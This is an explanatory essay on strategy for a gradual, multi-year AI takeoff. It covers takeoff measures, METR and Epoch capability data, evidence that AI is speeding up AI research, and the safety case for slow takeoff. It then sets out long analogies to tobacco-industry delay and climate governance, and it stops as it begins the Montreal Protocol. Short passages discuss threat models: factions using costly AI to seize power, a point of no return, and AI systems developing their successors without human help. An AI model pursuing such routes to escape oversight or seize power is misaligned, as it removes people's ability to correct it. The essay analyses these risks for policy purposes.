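# Governance and safety strategy for a gradual, multi-year AI takeoff

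## What a gradual takeoff is and why it needs its own strategy

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. A gradual takeoff lasts years and passes through many intermediate levels of capability. Older writing mostly calls it a slow or soft takeoff. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued since before 2010 about which kind to expect, and the answer affects what governments, AI developers and safety advocates should do now. If takeoff lasted a few days, only the safeguards already in place at its start would matter. Over five or ten years, legislatures can rewrite laws, engineers can learn from accidents, and voters and customers can get used to things that would once have alarmed them.

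Nobody knows whether takeoff will be gradual. A strategy for a gradual takeoff therefore covers what to prioritize if AI becomes transformative over several years and no single moment along the way looks decisive.

### Duration, jumps and timing

People who disagree about takeoff "speed" often mean different things by it. One meaning is duration. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three bands. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, as summarised in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) by the research group AI Impacts. A five-year takeoff is "moderate" on this scale, though most people who argue about takeoff today would call it slow.

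Whether a takeoff includes jumps is a separate question from how long it lasts. A jump is an abrupt gain that no one would expect from the earlier trend, such as one from a new training method that works far better than any before it. A takeoff with no jumps can still be over in eighteen months if small steps come every week, and a ten-year takeoff can include one enormous jump in its sixth year. The distinction matters because a developer who hopes to learn about the next system by studying the last one needs small steps, while a parliament mostly needs time.

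Forecasters use "timelines" to discuss when takeoff will start, and call them short if they expect very powerful AI soon. The start date is somewhat related to how long takeoff lasts, because useful early systems speed up research on later ones. A gradual takeoff therefore tends to put capable AI into the world earlier than a path on which little happens until a late breakthrough.

### Christiano's test and its arithmetic

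In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for slow takeoff. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and even that would be far outside modern experience. The intuition is that before AI is strong enough to double the economy in a year, weaker AI should already have been in use for a few years and made the economy grow very fast.

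AI Impacts looked for past episodes that would fail the test and found two. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Something similar most likely happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The records for those millennia are very thin, so this is weak evidence in either direction, but a failure of the test would have some precedent.

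A simple model shows what the test depends on. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Hold human output at 1 and let AI output, *A*, multiply by *g* every year. A one-year doubling starts when

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2).

| AI output multiplies yearly by | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Growth of world output over the four years before |
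|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 times |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50 times |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12 times |

If AI output triples yearly, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has grown from about 1.01 to 2 times human output. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this scenario barely passes the test.

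If AI output grows tenfold yearly, the one-year doubling of world output starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. World output has risen by only about 12 per cent over the previous four years, nearly all of it in the last year, so this example fails the test badly. Yet AI output grew at the same steady rate throughout, without any breakthrough. Smooth progress can look sudden in GDP because AI output is too small to notice until shortly before it exceeds human output.

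It is an extreme assumption that AI can perfectly substitute for people. If people and AI systems make each other more productive, the gains show up earlier, while the AI is still fairly weak, and even a modest effect of this kind makes takeoff look slower. A key disagreement is how much of this effect would remain close to full automation. One view is that the tasks AI cannot yet do will delay all the others, so growth comes in stages. The opposing view is that the big gains arrive only when a firm can remove people from a process altogether, so little growth would be visible until then.

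A more basic objection is that world output may be the wrong thing to watch. Strategy depends more on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks, and this could come before growth picks up. A new capability may at first exist only in systems that cost a million dollars a day to run. Such a system would be too expensive to replace a country's accountants, but a political faction or a military command might well pay for it. Economy-wide growth requires new products, new factories and reorganised firms, none of which might be needed to seize power. Rival states could also keep their best systems off the market.

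A partial historical parallel is that European states had conquered much of the Americas by 1700, when world output was still growing by well under 1 per cent a year. One reply is that Britain's population was by then growing more than twice as fast as it had in the Middle Ages, so national figures would have given an observer earlier notice than world totals. None of this proves that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. It could come years later. But the two are only loosely linked, and in the tenfold case above, a government that waited for growth to accelerate would have about a year's notice.

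### Where things stood in late 2026

Direct measures of capability avoid some of these problems but have others. The best known is the time horizon, and the standard reference for it is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its previous set of tasks. Doubling every 89 days is about a seventeenfold rise in a year, while the more commonly quoted doubling time of four months is an eightfold rise.

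The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

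*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and thirty minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, but beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means a steady doubling rate reflects more progress beyond thirty minutes than it did between two and thirty.

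METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker wherever the work called for judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models most effectively on tasks where a program can check the answer, but a program can't check whether a research direction is good.

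Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, the best score has risen fast but almost linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

AI progress appears to have sped up at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week investigation there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp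 of RSI?* reports that METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

These figures warrant caution. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much on trust. Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports, while measured progress only doubled. Either people overrate their own gains, or most of a researcher's extra output does not lead to better models. METR nonetheless saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

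Forecasters draw different conclusions from this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, less than a year away. He notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028 for an AI system that does AI research.

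Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, by contrast, that forecasters have relied on benchmarks because they had nothing better, and that data on real work at OpenAI and Google now show far shorter task lengths. The length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Others expect even slower change. They regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades because institutions change slowly.

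The two camps are looking at different companies. Naam makes little use of Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has, while the evidence for acceleration comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Zvi also concedes that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen a single step up and otherwise no change of pace. Whether takeoff looks gradual in late 2026 therefore depends partly on whether the observer can see unreleased models. The figures also don't show whether takeoff will be gradual, because a doubling in the pace of progress is equally consistent with the early years of a gradual takeoff and the start of a much shorter one.

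### Is gradual safer?

Most people who have thought about it believe, with reservations, that a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Researchers can study weaker systems before stronger ones exist, and can use each generation to help check the next. Making small changes also gives engineers a better chance of noticing that something has gone wrong. A sudden takeoff depends on whichever team happens to be in front, whereas a takeoff lasting several years lets outsiders see that a project is becoming dangerous and gives them time to impose controls on it.

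All of this assumes that weak systems are a fair guide to strong ones. If dangerous behaviour appears only above some level of ability, years of experiments below that level will mostly be reassuring, so a series of steps that each proved safe can mislead. Researchers may also have a faulty system to study and still not know how to fix it. Even after someone finds a fix, developers, standards bodies and governments have to agree that it works and adopt it, which alone could take years.

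The case against a gradual takeoff starts with society's growing dependence on AI. Firms and public services come to rely on it long before it is superhuman, and a society that depends on a technology is reluctant to scale it back. People may also grow less careful as systems improve, just as they rarely check a calculator's answers by hand. Much of the possible damage is structural risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any accident or malicious user.

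A longer takeoff also gives more companies and states a reason to join the race. Suppose a safe system costs 10 per cent more to build than an unsafe one. A small laboratory whose founders worry about catastrophe might pay that, but a company worth a trillion dollars, with shareholders and several close rivals, is harder to persuade. However, a long takeoff makes small and medium accidents more likely, and accidents frighten customers and legislators, who may then press for safety. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger.

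The hardest problem may be that with each year AI becomes more capable without causing a catastrophe, the people who predicted one look more alarmist. They may be wrong, but years without a catastrophe are poor evidence of that if the danger begins at a capability level that no AI has reached. A gradual takeoff also has no obvious moment at which to check for danger. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had one in the first nuclear test, and before it they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Societies that have given up a technology have mostly done so because the harm was visible or because they lost little by giving it up, and AI may meet neither condition until late in the takeoff.

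On balance, a gradual takeoff looks safer, mainly because it leaves more chances to correct mistakes. But people have to use those chances, and over the same years they also develop interests and habits that make correction harder.

### Short timelines as a route to a gradual takeoff

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Two outside writers reconstructed the reasoning in a 2023 essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully endorsed it. They accept that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but the argument is that this combination is unlikely.

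The argument for moving faster early rests on two main claims. The first is that coordination was easier while a handful of mostly cautious Western companies led the field than it would be later, when there would be more companies, some of them in China. The second is that there was little "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that developers could suddenly turn to training AI. Delay, such as a moratorium on large training runs, lets an overhang build up, and capability jumps when developers use it. On this view, moving faster early makes the later takeoff smoother and longer, and time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and regulators can respond to something they can see.

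Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a month during takeoff is worth compared with a month before it. One reader who commented on the essay guessed that a pause adds six months at today's level of capability but loses three at a higher one. At that rate, pressing ahead is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader guessed that the ratio for alignment research is ten to one.

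The simplest objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Its speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company can reliably make takeoff start earlier but not make it slower. If takeoff was going to be fast anyway, starting it earlier reduces the time to prepare without any benefit.

Events have since partly tested the premise about coordination. The Indian Express reports that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. Leading companies can apparently agree in public that they should slow down, which is more than many sceptics expected, but an actual slowdown would require much more than public agreement.

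Which broad plan is best arguably depends on how long timelines are and how hard alignment is. Under cooperative development, states and companies regulate AI step by step, through national laws and international agreements, and aim to have trustworthy developers build defensive uses first. The main alternatives are a race by one country or alliance to gain a decisive lead, and a global moratorium on the most advanced systems. Cooperative development looks best when timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy, because ordinary rule-making then has time to work and moderate safeguards are enough. If timelines are very short, the incentive to defect is too strong, and if alignment is very hard, a moratorium may be the only plan that helps. Governments can also tighten cooperation into a moratorium later, whereas a country that has started a race will find it difficult to go back.

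Late 2026 does not fit neatly into this scheme. If the faster forecasters are right, timelines are short, which counts against cooperation. But if takeoff is also gradual, governments still have some years to act on increasingly clear evidence, which could provide some of the benefits of long timelines. Short timelines combined with a gradual takeoff warrant a separate strategy.

### Five tasks

During a gradual takeoff, rules written for current AI will fit poorly three years later, so legislators need adaptive regulation, meaning rules with scheduled reviews and a set process for changing them as evidence arrives. But every review also gives industry a chance to weaken the rules.

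Governments and developers also have to learn from incidents while they are still small. For that to happen, companies have to report incidents they would rather not disclose, and someone needs the authority to act on those reports.

Agreeing on the evidence is a separate task, as the METR investigation shows. A few companies hold the most informative data about the pace of progress, and capable readers disagree about what the public data mean.

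Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users, firms and states after it first appears. In a gradual takeoff, a dangerous capability may take months or years to become widely available, but this delay helps only if defenders use it. Managing diffusion also means addressing structural effects, which build up even when every individual use of AI is legal and harmless.

The last task is for officials and the public to keep taking a risk seriously through years in which nothing terrible happens, while the industry they are trying to govern grows richer and harms that are already visible compete for their attention. Societies faced a similar problem with tobacco and climate change, and responded slowly.

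## Tobacco: how an industry delayed action on a known harm

Tobacco is probably the best-documented case of an industry delaying action on a slow harm. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1965 about 42 per cent of American adults still smoked, and the share did not fall below 10 per cent until 2024. Addiction explains some of this delay, as does the gap of decades between starting to smoke and developing cancer. But cigarette companies also deliberately prolonged it, and internal files made public through lawsuits show how.

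### The evidence in 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust and dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) investigated the cause by comparing patients in twenty London hospitals. Interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 without cancer about their smoking, pairing patients of the same sex and similar age, usually from the same hospital.

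Among the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. The odds of lung cancer were therefore about fourteen times higher for smokers, though this figure is imprecise because so few of the men with cancer were non-smokers. Doll and Hill also estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked, reaching about fifty times a non-smoker's risk at 25 or more cigarettes a day, but they called these estimates speculative.

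One weakness was that the interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients reported smoking no more than the others without the disease. A large American study published the same year also linked smoking to lung cancer.

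The disease appeared 20 to 50 years after people started smoking. By the time the deaths were obvious, about 96 per cent of the men in the comparison group had been smokers. A harm is hard to detect when almost everyone is exposed to its cause, because there are few unexposed people for comparison.

### How the companies bought time

In 1954 demand for cigarettes fell for the first time since the Great Depression. On 4 January that year, tobacco companies ran *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954) as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It announced the committee's creation. The companies wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that the statistics could equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research and to cooperate with anyone whose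 job was to protect public health. They never said what result would settle the question, so they could respond to each new study by calling for more research.

According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. By 1986 the committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares the tobacco and technology industries, acknowledges that much of this was good science. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive or smoking as dangerous. They preferred research on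 basic cancer biology or on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The grants also helped the industry in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

Peer review offers little protection against this, because reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, not whether its field is studying the wrong things. A study of pet birds can be technically faultless. Funding is also closely associated with findings. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports that 95.1 per cent of e-cigarette studies without conflicts of interest found potential harm, against 7.7 per cent of industry-funded ones. Some of that gap may come from the questions companies choose to fund rather than from biased answers, but either way a policymaker who simply counts papers will get the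 wrong impression.

British governments worked in partnership with the tobacco industry for about thirty years, as Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri recount in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). One committee that advised ministers on the science included industry nominees. Under a 1972 voluntary agreement, cigarette packs carried "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, on 6 per cent of the pack, after a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed. A 1989 planning document from a large tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work. The agreements still helped the industry because they delayed binding rules and gave companies credibility with ministers and access to them.

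The industry also targeted individual scientists. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a campaign between 1988 and 1998 to silence the researcher Stanton Glantz through advertising, lawsuits and attempts to get Congress to end his federal funding. Glantz co-wrote that account, but Abdalla and Abdalla also cite a 1995 Philip Morris document about the funding. Such a campaign can discourage research even if its target keeps his grant, because younger researchers may decide to study something else.

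### What ended the delay

Official reviews made the science harder to dispute. The US Public Health Service accepted in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but a 1958 Gallup survey found that only 44 per cent of Americans believed smoking caused cancer. In 1962, after a critical report by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, Surgeon General Luther Terry announced a committee to review the literature. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, Terry invited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, to nominate members alongside medical organisations and federal agencies. Nobody who had already taken a stand on smoking could serve. This selection process made it hard for the companies to dismiss the committee's conclusions as partisan.

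The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles and put the average smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. They were more cautious about nicotine, calling smoking a "habituation" rather than an addiction, and they proposed no specific remedies. Terry released the report on a Saturday in January 1964 to limit the effect on the stock market and get into the Sunday papers. By 1968, 78 per cent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. Congress required warnings on packs in 1965 and banned television and radio advertising a few years later.

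Smoking fell much more slowly than the belief that it was safe. The U.S. adult smoking rate went from 42.4 per cent in 1965 to 9.1 per cent in 2025, a little over half a percentage point a year, according to preliminary survey results in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). The rate dropped below 10 per cent 74 years after Doll and Hill's paper.

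Litigation then exposed what the companies had known. Researchers published the first studies of internal industry documents in 1995, 41 years after the Frank Statement. The documents showed that companies had known for decades that cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer, and had engineered them to be more addictive. In 1998 the big cigarette companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with most US states. The agreement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third body that studied indoor air, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. The federal government sued the industry under racketeering law in 1999 and won in 2006. The judge ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but appeals delayed the first newspaper and television advertisements until November 2017, according to *Exposure to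 Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

*America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) attributes much of the decline in smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and a change in what people thought acceptable in public. Officials can measure the effects of taxes and bans. For example, a state that raises its cigarette tax can compare sales before and after, and with sales in states that did not. Doll and Hill observed that when Britain raised its tobacco duty sharply in 1947, many people cut down a great deal but often returned to some or all of their old consumption within months. A single tax rise evidently wasn't enough, but sustained effort is politically vulnerable once it succeeds. The Trump administration has eliminated the federal Office on Smoking and Health and its advertising campaign featuring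 former smokers.

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It came into force in 2005 and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect tobacco policy "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under the guidelines, officials should keep contact with the industry to a minimum, make any contact public, and refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements. In effect, the guidelines rule out the approach Britain had taken until about 1990.

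Gilmore and colleagues consider Article 5.3 essential to later progress, and note that Britain now has some of the strictest tobacco policies in the world. The American case weakens this argument slightly, because the United States signed the convention but has not ratified it, and its smoking rate still fell to 9 per cent. The article has also been hard to enforce. Companies work through front groups and approach officials outside health ministries, who often know little about the rule. They also now cite e-cigarettes as a reason to let them back into policymaking.

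### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla named their paper after Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert effort to recruit friendly scientists. They identify four things tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a responsible image, influence over institutions, influence over what individual scientists studied, and a supply of sympathetic academics. They look for the same effects in technology companies' funding of research on AI and its ethics.

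Their main evidence comes from the public CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020, 33 had disclosed enough to classify. Nineteen of those 33, or 58 per cent, had received funding directly from a large technology company. Counting graduate funding and past employment, including internships, raises the figure to 32. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, every ethics workshop but one from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent technology-company affiliation, and the exception had four heads of AI from large banks.

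The 58 per cent figure is uncertain because the funding of 16 of the 49 is unknown. The share would be 39 per cent if none of them took company money and 71 per cent if all of them did. In the paper's own tables, the share with direct funding is also 58 per cent among AI researchers in general at the same four universities. This counts against the idea that companies single out ethicists, and is what one would expect if they were simply paying for AI research, including ethics research. Abdalla and Abdalla argue, without alleging a deliberate plan, that funding affects research whether or not anyone intends it to, because academics who need grants will adjust their questions to suit the people who award them.

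This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it. A stronger test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI researchers, as the e-cigarette figures do for tobacco. Leaked Google documents are more direct evidence of pressure, though that pressure was on the company's own staff. Managers told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations teams before publishing on some topics.

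Abdalla and Abdalla are also open about why they chose tobacco. Academics who read early drafts got defensive and said peer review would protect them, and the tobacco comparison made readers take conflicts of interest more seriously. That may be a good way to start an argument, but it is a reason to check how much the paper persuades through its evidence and how much through readers' dislike of cigarette companies.

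### How far the comparison holds

Cigarettes offer little social benefit, so a health ministry loses almost nothing by refusing to deal with tobacco companies. AI is already useful in medicine, science and office work, and its developers hold much of the evidence a regulator needs. METR could not have studied the pace of research at Anthropic without the company's permission, and even then it had to accept heavy redactions. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. A ban on contact modelled on Article 5.3 would leave AI regulators badly informed.

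Gilmore and colleagues would reply that the conflict of interest comes from the pursuit of profit, and that the product only determines how much damage follows. This seems right but incomplete. They also accept that governments may need to consult companies when implementing policy, and they suggest taxing an industry to fund independently administered research. A workable version for AI would require developers to supply accurate data and technical advice, but bar them from drafting the rules or choosing the reviewers. The 1964 committee, which excluded everyone who had taken a position, is a less certain model, because the same rule would exclude many of the best-qualified AI researchers. The nearest equivalent, the International AI Safety Report, has to find agreement among people who already disagree.

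The harm from tobacco is also much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Tobacco kills more than 8 million people a year, and Doll and Hill could make their case only because hundreds of patients were already ill. Nobody can run that study on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and waiting for equivalent evidence would mean waiting until it was too late to prevent one. Because such evidence is missing, doubt about catastrophic AI risk is often sincere, and asking for more evidence is not enough to liken someone to a cigarette company. The tobacco companies' doubt was dishonest because their internal findings contradicted it. Comparing private evidence with public claims would be a fair test of an AI developer too. The test should cover exaggeration as well as denial, since an AI company can attract investors by making its systems sound more powerful than they are.

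Some AI companies warn about their own products and ask for regulation, and Amodei has called for a slowdown, which a cigarette executive would have been unlikely to do in 1954. But the Frank Statement also promised cooperation in the public interest, and that promise required very little of its signatories. Support for a particular binding rule, with penalties and a date, is better evidence of good faith than support for regulation in general, especially while the AI industry is spending money on American elections. The slowdown Amodei proposed was voluntary. That may have been all a company could offer without a government to enforce it, but the British record suggests that officials should treat such offers as a stopgap while they write the law.

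The Surgeon General's report came 14 years after Doll and Hill's paper, and the Master Settlement Agreement came 48 years after it. A gradual AI takeoff might last only five or ten years. The most useful evidence against the cigarette companies stayed in their own files for decades until courts forced them to release it. AI regulators would therefore need a legal right to inspect developers' internal safety evidence from the start, before anyone has been harmed enough to sue.

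## Climate change and antimicrobial resistance: harms that build up over decades

Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are in some ways harder to govern than tobacco. Nearly everyone contributes to them, mostly through useful activities, and much of the evidence has been public for decades. Both are cumulative risks, which grow through many small additions, none of which looks decisive.

### Why falling emissions can still make things worse

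Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, and each year's emissions are a flow into it. A stock grows whenever more flows in than out, even if the inflow is falling.

Suppose 12 units of a gas enter the atmosphere every year and natural processes remove 4, so the stock grows by 8 units a year. If governments halve emissions to 6 units, the stock still grows by 2 units a year. If they take ten years to halve emissions at a steady rate, the stock grows every year, by about 50 units in total, even though a minister could truthfully report ten years of falling emissions.

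In the same example, delay forces governments to cut emissions much faster. Suppose the stock can grow by only 100 more units before it does serious damage. Governments that start now have 25 years to bring emissions down steadily to 4 units, the level at which the stock stops growing. If they wait ten years, the stock grows by 80 of those units, and they have only five years to make the same cut.

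Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether educated adults understand this. They gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short description of how greenhouse gases build up, then a graph in which the concentration of carbon dioxide changed gradually and levelled off by 2100. The students had to sketch the emissions and removal that would produce that curve. In any correct sketch, emissions equal removal once the concentration is level. But 84 per cent of the students drew something physically impossible, and nearly two-thirds drew emissions staying above removal while the concentration levelled off. Many drew emissions with the same shape as the concentration curve.

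The students misunderstood how emissions and concentrations are related. They did not fail to notice gradual change, since they could see the whole curve. Someone who thinks concentrations follow emissions will expect a quick recovery whenever society decides to act, so waiting for more evidence of harm seems reasonable. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that this error may explain low support for climate policy better than impatience or scientific uncertainty does.

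The experiment doesn't establish that last claim, because it measured the error but didn't test whether correcting it would change anyone's politics. Some of the students may also just have been bad at drawing graphs. The history of smoking suggests that correct beliefs are not enough, since most Americans accepted the link with cancer decades before most smokers had quit.

### What the IPCC achieved

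The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected bureau chooses several hundred of them to write the assessments, unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the scientists must respond to every comment. The 2021 report on the physical science received about 78,000 comments.

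Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The authors can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters don't support. The procedure is slow, with five to seven years between full assessments, and it favours cautious language. But a government that has approved the text can't easily dismiss it.

The panel's conclusions grew firmer over time. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, in 2007 it judged human activity "very likely" to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Meanwhile, global emissions rose by about half from their 1990 level. In 2024 they reached the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, up 2.3 per cent from the year before, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*.

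Sterman (2011), in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, called the IPCC extraordinarily successful at assembling knowledge but saw poor communication of risk as a major bottleneck. Better communication would probably have helped. But the IPCC also couldn't bind anyone, and a country that cut emissions early would pay the full cost while sharing the benefit with the world. Fossil fuel companies also had reasons to prolong doubt. Good monitoring didn't remove any of these obstacles.

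### From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was governments' first attempt at binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It set targets for industrialised countries, which together were to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and China's emissions were about to grow greatly. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and Canada later withdrew. The remaining countries met their targets collectively, partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed, but global emissions kept rising.

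The fixed targets also expired, so governments had to negotiate and ratify a new set. Amendments setting targets for 2013 to 2020 came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, and a collective review of progress precedes each round. Countries have a legal duty to submit pledges but no duty to achieve them. Leaving out that second duty was necessary to get nearly every country to take part, including China, India and, intermittently, the United States.

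Around the time of the Paris Agreement, projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives 2.8°C on current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges in full. Not all of this progress is due to the agreement. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, largely because of Chinese mass production and subsidies that began before the agreement.

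Governments must revisit their climate pledges every five years, but this does not guarantee that they do more each time, and the latest round added little. Projected warming if pledges are fully implemented fell by about 0.3°C from the previous year's estimate, but UNEP attributes 0.1°C of this to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. By September 2025, months after the original deadline, only 60 parties, with 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted pledges for 2035. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that thirteen countries with less than 1 per cent of emissions had updated their targets for 2030, and that countries were not on track to meet the existing ones.

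As in the worked example, delay has made the required cuts steeper. UNEP calculated in 2019 that limiting warming to 1.5°C would have required emissions cuts of 3.3 per cent a year if countries had started in 2010, but 7.6 per cent a year if they started in 2020. Meeting that limit now requires emissions 55 per cent below their 2019 level by 2035, according to Eos' *UN emissions gap report despite progress world still far behind climate targets*, or cuts of roughly 8 per cent a year for a decade. For comparison, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded aircraft and closed offices.

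### Why the Montreal Protocol worked faster

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

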